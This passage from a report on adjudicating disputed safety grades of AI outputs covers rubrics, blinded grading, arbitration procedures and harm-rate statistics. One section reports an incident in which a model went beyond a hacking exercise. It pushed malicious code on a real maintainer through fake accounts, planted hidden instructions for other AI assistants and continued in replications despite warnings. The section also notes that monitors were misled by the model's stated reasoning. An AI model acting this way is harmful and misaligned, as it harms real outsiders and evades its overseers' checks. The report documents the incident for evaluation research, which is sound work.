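| Left out | 67 | 382 | 17.5% |
| Fifth rater decides | 124 | 525 | 23.6% |
| All harmful | 210 | 525 | 40.0% |

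The highest rate is more than three times the lowest, although nobody changed a grade. Leaving out the disputed responses gives the same result as assuming that they are harmful as often as the rest, but the fifth rater found harm in 40% of the disputed responses, more than twice the rate among those on which the annotators agreed.

The fifth rater's decisions did not change the order of the models. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest harm rate before and after adjudication (25.8% and 32.0%), Grok-3 came second (17.1% and 22.9%) and Microsoft's own Phi-4 had the lowest (10.1% and 16.0%). The disputes would therefore matter little to a customer choosing between the three, but they would matter to a company that had promised not to release any model with a harm rate above 20%, because Grok-3 would pass or fail depending on whether the disputed responses counted.

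Kim and colleagues report that the fifth rater flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the type of harm. They conclude that this kind of grading needs people with relevant experience, in which case the overall harm rate of 23.6% is probably too low. The totals support this only weakly. Exactly one of the two annotators flagged each disputed response as harmful, so on average they flagged these responses 50% of the time, only slightly more often than the fifth rater's 40%. Another adjudicator might have upheld 30% or 60%, and each change of ten percentage points would move the overall harm rate by 2.7 points. Kim and colleagues accept that measuring the reliability of such decisions would require several adjudicators.

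### Two readings of one incident

Neither protocol was designed for an agent's transcript, which can record many hours of actions and reasoning. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident in one of its own evaluations. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, and had left the internet connection on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

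In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. Any rubric would count these actions as harmful, but it was harder to judge whether the model believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise, as it repeatedly wrote in its reasoning. In August, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) quoted AISI researchers who were not yet sure when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world.

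Anthropic had already changed its mind about a similar question. In July, it described three other incidents, from its own tests, as closer to operational failures because Claude regularly called the internet a simulation. By September, after running experiments on the same transcripts, it blamed Claude's biased reasoning and recklessness instead. Staff conceded that they had relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

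AISI used the same kind of experiment in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. With all 16 statements included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, although when asked separately it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

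Like a biopsy in screening, these experiments provide new evidence rather than another reader's opinion. They can't establish what the model "believed" in the original run, but they make it hard to argue that the attack was an innocent mistake that better information would have prevented.

Järviniemi and colleagues also published the reasons for their reading. They listed 15 types of justification that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and explained why they consider them invalid. Mythos 5 used 14 of them. In 90% of its answers, for instance, it pointed to a project file containing instructions for Claude, but the team notes that many human programmers use Claude and keep such a file. Anyone who thinks the team was too harsh can dispute the list item by item.

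The two organisations agreed on much of the case. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI attributed the model's conduct to "motivated reasoning", which favours whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task. In its September assessment, Anthropic had found similarly biased reasoning in the same model during a comparable incident.

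Järviniemi and colleagues disagreed with Anthropic about why newer models behave better. In AISI's wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Claude Opus 5.5. But the newer models also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore would not credit the improvement to better training. Anthropic's September assessment had suggested that changes in training explained a similar improvement. It offered some evidence, since adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

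Anthropic's explanation is more favourable to the company than the alternative, which is a reason to check it but doesn't make it wrong. A third person could not settle the question by rereading the transcripts, because a model may take exactly the same actions whether it behaves well because of good training or because it suspects a test. Settling it would require a test that the newer models don't recognise as one.

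### How independent the two readings were

AISI (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but Järviniemi and colleagues write that the two groups worked closely together and discussed their findings during the investigation, so neither reading was blinded. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each team had finished before hearing from the other. Their disagreement about newer models is perhaps more informative, since it remained after they had discussed their findings.

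AISI used Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to run its simulations and classify every output, and Opus 5 was also one of the models under test. The main text doesn't report how often human readers agreed with Opus 5's classifications. That figure would be useful because automated classifiers can get cases wrong. In Anthropic's September assessment, new automated monitors tested on the company's own earlier incidents missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A human arbitrator who reads a model's reasoning before looking at its actions could make the same mistake.

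Even with a reliable classifier, the result depends on how the rubric defines its categories. In the replication of the incident, Järviniemi and colleagues sorted each run into one of five categories and then merged these into two. Across ten models, 42% of runs counted as continuing the attack, including those in which the model had only begun to prepare for one. The rest counted as stopping, though in most of them the model left its earlier actions against the maintainer in place. A stricter grader could argue that a model is still doing harm if it knows about its own malicious submission and doesn't withdraw it. Under that rule, the share of runs counted as continuing would be much higher than 42%.

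### Who may settle the dispute

Authors often settle the disputes in their own studies, as Zhou and colleagues did in their audit of 185 responses. They know the rubric best but also know which result would make a better paper. Kim and colleagues gave their disputes to a fifth person, although all three authors were among the original graders. They acknowledge that, as employees of a company that builds AI, they could have a motive, conscious or not, to define harms in ways that suit the company. Hiding the models' names gave them some protection, which was worthwhile given that Phi-4 came out best.

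A lab that grades only its own new model can't use this protection, because every grader knows whose outputs they are reading. It could restore some of that protection by mixing in unlabeled outputs from competitors' models and its own older models.

A lab's own staff can see complete transcripts, ask colleagues about the training, and run experiments without anyone's permission, but their disagreements are harder for outsiders to see. In the summary of its September assessment, Anthropic colour-codes how worrying each model's behaviour was, from green to red, and calls the ratings subjective, but doesn't say how many people rated each transcript or how they resolved any differences. The main text of AISI's report doesn't cover disagreements among its own readers either. A government institute is more independent than a developer, but it still needs two of its own people to read each transcript.

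Outside assessors have less reason to favour the developer, but they usually depend on it for access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate Anthropic's own incidents for an initial eight weeks. It can see transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees may give it confidential information. AISI is also sharing its Mythos 5 transcripts with METR for a separate review. That review is closer to a third reading, although METR will already have both published readings when it starts.

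Preparing for an outside reader has already proved useful. Anthropic found its first three incidents with an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no other incidents as severe. An arbitrator could not have corrected the original miss, because nobody had flagged those transcripts for a second look.

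Since then, developers have begun to give outsiders standing access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A handful of assessors can't reread every disputed output in a large evaluation, but they could reread a random sample of the disputes that staff had settled and publish how often they would have decided differently.

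Developers can still decide which models outsiders see and when. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that, for the first time, Anthropic released a model without sending it to the institute beforehand. The institute tested Mythos 5.1 later, when its findings could no longer affect the decision to release it.

An outside assessor may be impartial between companies but still miss what is wrong with a pitying answer if they have graded very few conversations about disability. England's screening programme sets a minimum caseload for arbitrators and audits their decisions, but neither *STAR* nor *DisaBench* describes similar requirements.

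## A procedure for disputed outputs, with a worked example

A lab that wants to measure how often an AI model breaks a written policy can settle disputed outputs in nine steps. The table shows the basis for each step. "Cohort data" are records of routine screening, "reader studies" are tests in which people judged a fixed set of cases, and "model" here means a calculation. "Judgement" means nobody has tested whether the step helps.

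| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Write a rubric with rulings on known hard cases, and let graders mark an output as defensible either way | Reader studies for the rulings; a model for the mark |
| 2. Collect two blind grades in random order, with the model's identity hidden | Cohort data for blinding and order; judgement for hiding the model |
| 3. Define a dispute before grading starts | Judgement |
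| 4. Sort disputes by cause | Judgement |
| 5. Give routine disputes to one arbitrator, and severe or novel ones to a panel that votes before it talks | Cohort data for adjudication; judgement for who does it and how |
| 6. Escalate on a single flag where a miss would be grave | Model |
| 7. Reread a sample of agreed outputs | Cohort data for the problem; a model for the sample size |
| 8. Keep sessions short and mix in known cases | Judgement; cohort data count against short sessions |
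| 9. Add each ruling to a dated rubric | Judgement |

No randomised trial supports any of the steps. The CO-OPS trial found no benefit from having the two readers work in opposite orders.

### Rules to fix before grading

For each type of output that divided graders in earlier evaluations, the rubric should describe the case, the decision and the reason. Many disputes among retina specialists disappeared once they agreed on exact definitions. But clearer criteria may not be enough. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes two people who judged whether AI customer-service agents had followed a written policy. They met to align their criteria and then regraded separately. Raw agreement rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa stayed at 0.31 because both now passed more cases.

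Graders should answer "harmful" or "harmless" and then tick a box if the opposite answer would also be defensible. Weidinger and colleagues put a similar box on their form for ratings that annotators were unsure about. The tick preserves information that a forced choice loses, as Guerdan and colleagues proved, and the lab can still calculate its harm rate from the "harmful" and "harmless" answers.

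A middle category is riskier. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had annotators place borderline responses in the middle of a numerical scale and relied on a review of disagreements to trigger a second look. If two annotators both chose the middle, that review would miss the case.

When two graders answer yes or no, the simplest definition of a dispute is that their answers differ. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) used a wider gap, a spread of at least two points between three annotators' scores, as one trigger for adjudication. That works for a severity score, but calculating a harm rate requires a decision on every output whose graders gave opposite answers. Before grading starts, the lab should write down its definition of a dispute, its list of grave topics and the number of votes a panel needs, so that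 it can't later choose the versions that give the better result.

### Collecting the first grades

Two people grade each output without seeing each other's answers, because English second readers tended to copy recalls they could see. Cooper and colleagues note that the English software lets a second reader change the blinding setting mid-session. A grading tool should not allow this.

The tool shuffles the models' outputs together because graders' thresholds are likely to drift as they work. It also removes the models' names, which is a stronger safeguard than an instruction to ignore the model's identity, such as the one *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* gave its AI adjudicator. Even without names, graders may recognise a model by its style.

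For every flag and tick, the grader quotes the passage that mattered and names the rubric clause. Oesterling and colleagues warn that written reasons add substantially to the work, so it makes sense to skip them for plain passes. If a dispute arises, the lab can ask the grader who passed the output for a reason, and ask about a few undisputed passes at the same time so that the request doesn't reveal the dispute.

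Of the steps in this procedure, short sessions have the weakest support. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no significant loss of detection in long sessions and concluded that readers of screening mammograms should choose their own session length. Sessions of under an hour are still a reasonable default for long transcripts and distressing material, because these differ from mammograms. The evidence for limiting the working day is stronger and comes from the studies of long shifts in *Fatigue in radiology*.

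The lab can mix in unmarked cases with known answers to check whether graders are still paying attention, as airport security does with simulated threats. It can take these cases from earlier panel decisions, ideally unanimous ones. But they are a poor measure of one person's skill. If a grader catches 16 of 20 harmful test cases, the grader's true sensitivity could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Two hundred such cases spread over ten graders would be enough to estimate the group's average to within about six percentage points.

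### Sorting and settling disputes

A coordinator who doesn't know which model wrote the output reads both graders' reasons, decides why they disagreed, and records the cause before anyone assigns a final label. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) proposes this order, but it is untested because only Reynolds has labeled the pilot's 54 outputs so far.

A lab could easily overlook one of the causes Reynolds lists, a fault in the test item itself. In one of the pilot's prompts, "the previous instruction" could refer to either of two instructions, and the three models under test did not all follow the same one.

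| Cause of the dispute | What the lab does |
|---|---|
| A grader overlooked or misread something | One arbitrator decides |
| A grader lacked part of the conversation | Both regrade separately with the full text; an arbitrator decides if they still differ |
| The test item is faulty | The lab withdraws it for every model and reports how many it withdrew |
| The rubric doesn't cover the case | A panel decides and writes a ruling |
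| The graders hold different values | A panel gives a provisional label, and the output counts as unresolved until the policy's owners decide whose view applies |

*SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, used much the same procedure for faulty and ambiguous items. Of 57 items with inconsistent labels, the team removed 21 that did not target the intended risk, and flagged and kept the other 36, which were ambiguous.

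The arbitrator first decides from the output and the rubric alone, then reads the two reasons, without names and in random order, and confirms or changes the decision. The arbitrator should be able to reject both reasons. In *Peerify* (2026), a human arbitrator chose between two AI systems' labels for claims in peer reviews, without knowing which system had given which label, and found both wrong in about one dispute in ten. A yes-or-no question has no third label, but an arbitrator who rejects both reasons can send the output to the panel as a gap in the rubric.

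In *SafeTutors*, the two annotators discussed their disagreements before a senior researcher stepped in. This saves the senior researcher's time, but a junior grader may give in without being persuaded. A lab whose senior researchers have enough time should send routine disputes straight to them.

A panel decides disputes about grave topics and cases that no ruling covers. Its three members vote privately, read the reasons, discuss the case, and vote again. The lab keeps both votes so it can see how often discussion changed the result. Public Health England allows either a single arbitrator or a panel but gives no advice on when panel members should vote. The private first vote is meant to limit the influence of dominant members, but nobody has shown that it improves decisions.

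On topics such as weapons, a single flag should be enough to alert the people who build safeguards, before anyone settles the dispute. At the error rates used earlier, this is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm. A single flag should not determine the label, because counting every lone flag as harmful would nearly triple the harm rate in the example below.

### Keeping the rubric up to date

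Each ruling goes into the next version of the rubric with a number and a date. The date matters because a ruling can change the harm rate as well as the level of agreement. Im's annotators passed more cases after their meeting partly because they had decided to ignore missteps that the agent later corrected.

Labs could be tempted to write lenient rulings once they have seen how their own model behaved. Reynolds noticed the ambiguous instruction only after reading the models' answers, so he left the expected answer unchanged and referred the item to later reviewers who would not see those answers. A panel has to read the output it rules on, but it can work without seeing the model's name and agree on the ruling's wording before anyone counts how many other outputs it would change. If the lab applies a new ruling to the current evaluation, it should regrade all similar outputs from every model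 and publish the harm rate from before and after the regrade.

An LLM judge should be checked again after each revision. In an experiment Reynolds cites, judges given altered definitions of safety changed about 5% of their verdicts, although following the definitions would have changed more than 15%.

### Two models and 2,000 outputs

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 1,000 prompts. Sixty of A's outputs and 40 of B's are harmful, so the overall rate is 5%. Each grader catches 80% of harmful outputs, wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones and errs independently of the others. Ten graders share the 4,000 first grades.

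| First two grades | Outputs | Of which harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 69 | 64 |
| They disagree | 213 | 32 |
| Both pass | 1,719 | 4 |

The outputs add up to 2,001 because of rounding. The coordinator sends 20 of the 213 disputes to a panel and 193 to single arbitrators. If the panel and the arbitrators all make errors at the same rates as the first graders, they uphold about 26 of the 32 correct flags and 9 of the 181 false alarms. The lab ends up with 103 harmful labels, about 90 of them correct, and a harm rate of 5.2%.

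It then rereads a random tenth of the 1,719 agreed-safe outputs, which is 172. Suppose the auditors find nothing harmful. If a share p of the whole group were harmful, the chance of drawing 172 harmless outputs would be about

(1 − p)¹⁷²

This falls to 5% when p is 1.7%. The lab can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1.7% of the agreed-safe outputs, or about 30 of them, are harmful. This bound is roughly three divided by the number of outputs audited, so lowering it to 0.5% would require auditing about 600.

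In this example, only four of the agreed-safe outputs are harmful, and a 10% sample would include none of them about two times in three. The audit would therefore probably be clean, but a clean audit doesn't rule out many more misses than four. Thirty missed harmful outputs would add 1.5 percentage points to the harm rate.

The bound also holds only if auditors never miss a harmful output. If they catch only 80% of them, the bound rises to about 2.2%, or 37 outputs. At the same error rates, auditors would wrongly flag about 9 of the 172, so an arbitrator has to check every audit flag. Each confirmed miss represents about ten in the whole group, so one mistake by the arbitrator would change the estimate by about ten outputs.

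The 69 agreed flags deserve a second look too, since about five are false alarms. There are few enough to reread them all.

### One story from start to finish

One of model A's outputs is the story in which a village shopkeeper warns customers that a minority family will cheat them. The rubric in force passes labelled fiction unless it "promotes" hatred, but it doesn't define "promotes".

The first grader reads the story between a refusal and a recipe, with nothing to show which model wrote it. She passes it because she reads it as a portrait of a bigot, but ticks the box because she could also defend flagging it. The second grader reads it on another day, with the outputs in a different order. He flags it, quoting the shopkeeper's speech and noting that no other character objects. Because their answers differ, the story counts as disputed under the definition the lab wrote in advance.

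The coordinator sees that both graders had the full text and that neither made a slip, since both noticed the speech. They disagree about what "promotes" means. Annotators in Weidinger and colleagues' study had the same disagreement. One passed a story about discrimination against Asian women, reasoning that it showed the characters overcoming prejudice. The shopkeeper's story does not show this, and no ruling covers it, so it goes to the panel. Hateful fiction is not on the lab's list of grave topics, and the single flag does not trigger an alert.

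The panel includes someone from a minority group. The three members vote separately, two to pass and one to flag. In the discussion, the dissenter points out that the user asked only for a village story and the model added the bigotry unprompted. The others agree that this is odd but find nothing in the policy that makes it a violation. The second vote is also two to one, so the output passes under the lab's majority rule. The panel then writes a ruling that a character's bigoted speech passes in labelled fiction unless the narrator or the plot presents it as true.

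The lab records the story as harmless in the results and keeps both grades, the tick, and all six panel votes. It then searches both models' outputs for other stories with bigoted characters, including those on which graders agreed. People regrade these stories under the ruling without knowing which model wrote them. The lab adds the disputed story to the next rubric as an example. The story would make a poor hidden test case, because a careful grader could still flag it.

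If the second grader had also rated the story safe, it would have gone into the agreed-safe outputs and had a one-in-ten chance of being reread.

### What to report

Readers need enough figures to recalculate the harm rate under a different rule. In *DisaBench*, the same grades gave a harm rate of 12.8% under one rule and 40.0% under another. The table below is a template, filled in with the example's figures. Suppose the panel left six outputs in the second-to-last group unresolved.

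| | Model A | Model B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders flagged | 41 | 28 | 69 |
| Disputed | 109 (10.9%) | 104 (10.4%) | 213 (10.6%) |
| Both graders passed | 851 | 868 | 1,719 |
| Agreement before adjudication | 89% | 90% | 89% |
| Kappa before adjudication | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Harm rate if no dispute counts as harmful | 4.1% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Harm rate with disputes left out | 4.6% | 3.1% | 3.8% |
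| Harm rate after adjudication | 6.1% | 4.3% | 5.2% |
| Harm rate if every dispute counts as harmful | 14.9% | 13.2% | 14.1% |
| Left unresolved | 4 (0.4%) | 2 (0.2%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| Harmful outputs found in the audit | 0 of 85 | 0 of 87 | 0 of 172 |
| Upper bound for agreed-safe outputs | 3.5% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

The harm rate after adjudication uses the panel's provisional labels for the six unresolved outputs. If two of those labels are "harmful" and four are "harmless", the overall rate could be from 5.1% to 5.4% once the policy's owners decide. The graders are equally accurate on both models, so kappa is lower for model B only because B produces harmful outputs less often.

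Alongside the table, the lab should give the rubric's version and date, its definition of a dispute, the results on known cases, and who arbitrated. It should also say how often arbitrators changed their minds after reading the graders' reasons.

*AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how AI agents respond to risk, offers a partial precedent. The team recorded final labels separately from individual ones, and reported that three annotators agreed unanimously on 165 items, split two to one on 67, and all chose different labels on 11. These counts exclude eight sampled items that the team dropped. Including them would lower the share of unanimous items only from 68% to 66%, but a lab that dropped more of its hardest outputs could make its graders look much more consistent than they are.

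The dispute rate also depends on how many questions graders answer. Im's two annotators disagreed on at least one of three questions in 62 of 120 cases, but on only 80 of the 360 individual answers. The sample deliberately included cases on which automated evaluators disagreed, so neither figure shows what dispute rate a lab should expect.

### Cost, delay and false precision

The obvious objection is cost. The table below takes six minutes per reading from Weidinger and colleagues' study, and its other times are guesses.

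| Work | Time for each | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 first grades | 6 minutes | 400 |
| 400 known cases (40 per grader) | 6 minutes | 40 |
| Sorting 213 disputes | 3 minutes | 11 |
| 193 single arbitrations | 12 minutes | 39 |
| 20 panel decisions | 20 minutes for each of three people | 20 |
| 172 audits and 9 arbitrations of audit flags | 6 and 12 minutes | 19 |
| Total | | 529 |

The full procedure takes more than two and a half times the 200 hours needed to grade each output once. Most of the extra time goes to the second grade, while settling the disputes takes only 70 hours.

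A lab with only 200 hours would still do better to run the full procedure on fewer outputs. If the true harm rate is 5%, single grading of all 2,000 outputs would give 8.8%, with a sampling error of about 1.2 points either way. The full procedure on about 750 outputs would take the same time and give 5.2%, with a sampling error of about 1.6 points. Single grading is competitive only if the lab knows its graders' error rates well enough to correct for them.

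An LLM judge could supply one of the two first grades and save up to 200 hours, provided that it misses no more harm than people do. Letting graders mark several answers as reasonable may also save time. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) simulated the choice of an LLM judge in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, the first version of their work on response sets. They found that one human rating per item worked as well as three when raters had this option. Nobody has tested whether real harm graders would save as much.

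Ten graders who work five hours a day would need about nine working days for the first grades and known cases. Arbitrators can start on the second day, so they might add only a day or two at the end.

The lab can make some decisions before adjudication. After the first grades, it knows that adjudication will put the harm rate between 3.4% and 14.1%, so the release depends on the disputed outputs only if the lab's limit falls within that range. If the lab has promised not to release a model with a rate above 20%, the model will meet that limit however the disputes are resolved. If the limit is 2%, the model will exceed it. The lab would still have to allow for harmful outputs that both graders passed.

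False precision is the most serious of the three objections. The work behind the 5.2% rate makes it look more exact than it is. Sampling error alone gives a range of 4.2% to 6.1%, and the rate would be 6.6% if arbitrators settled disputes only as accurately as the Norwegian consensus meetings appear to have done. Neither the 5.2% nor the 6.6% includes anything the audit missed.

The comparison between the models is even less certain. Model A's rate is 1.8 points higher than B's, but if we treat the outputs as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 3.7 points. Comparing the two models' answers prompt by prompt might narrow the interval. The audit bound also allows for about 29 missed outputs from either model, which is more than the gap of 18 between them. On this evidence, the lab could say that A is probably more harmful, but it should not promise customers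 that B is a third safer.

The lab should therefore round the headline rate to a whole number, print the range beside it, and keep the decimals for the table.
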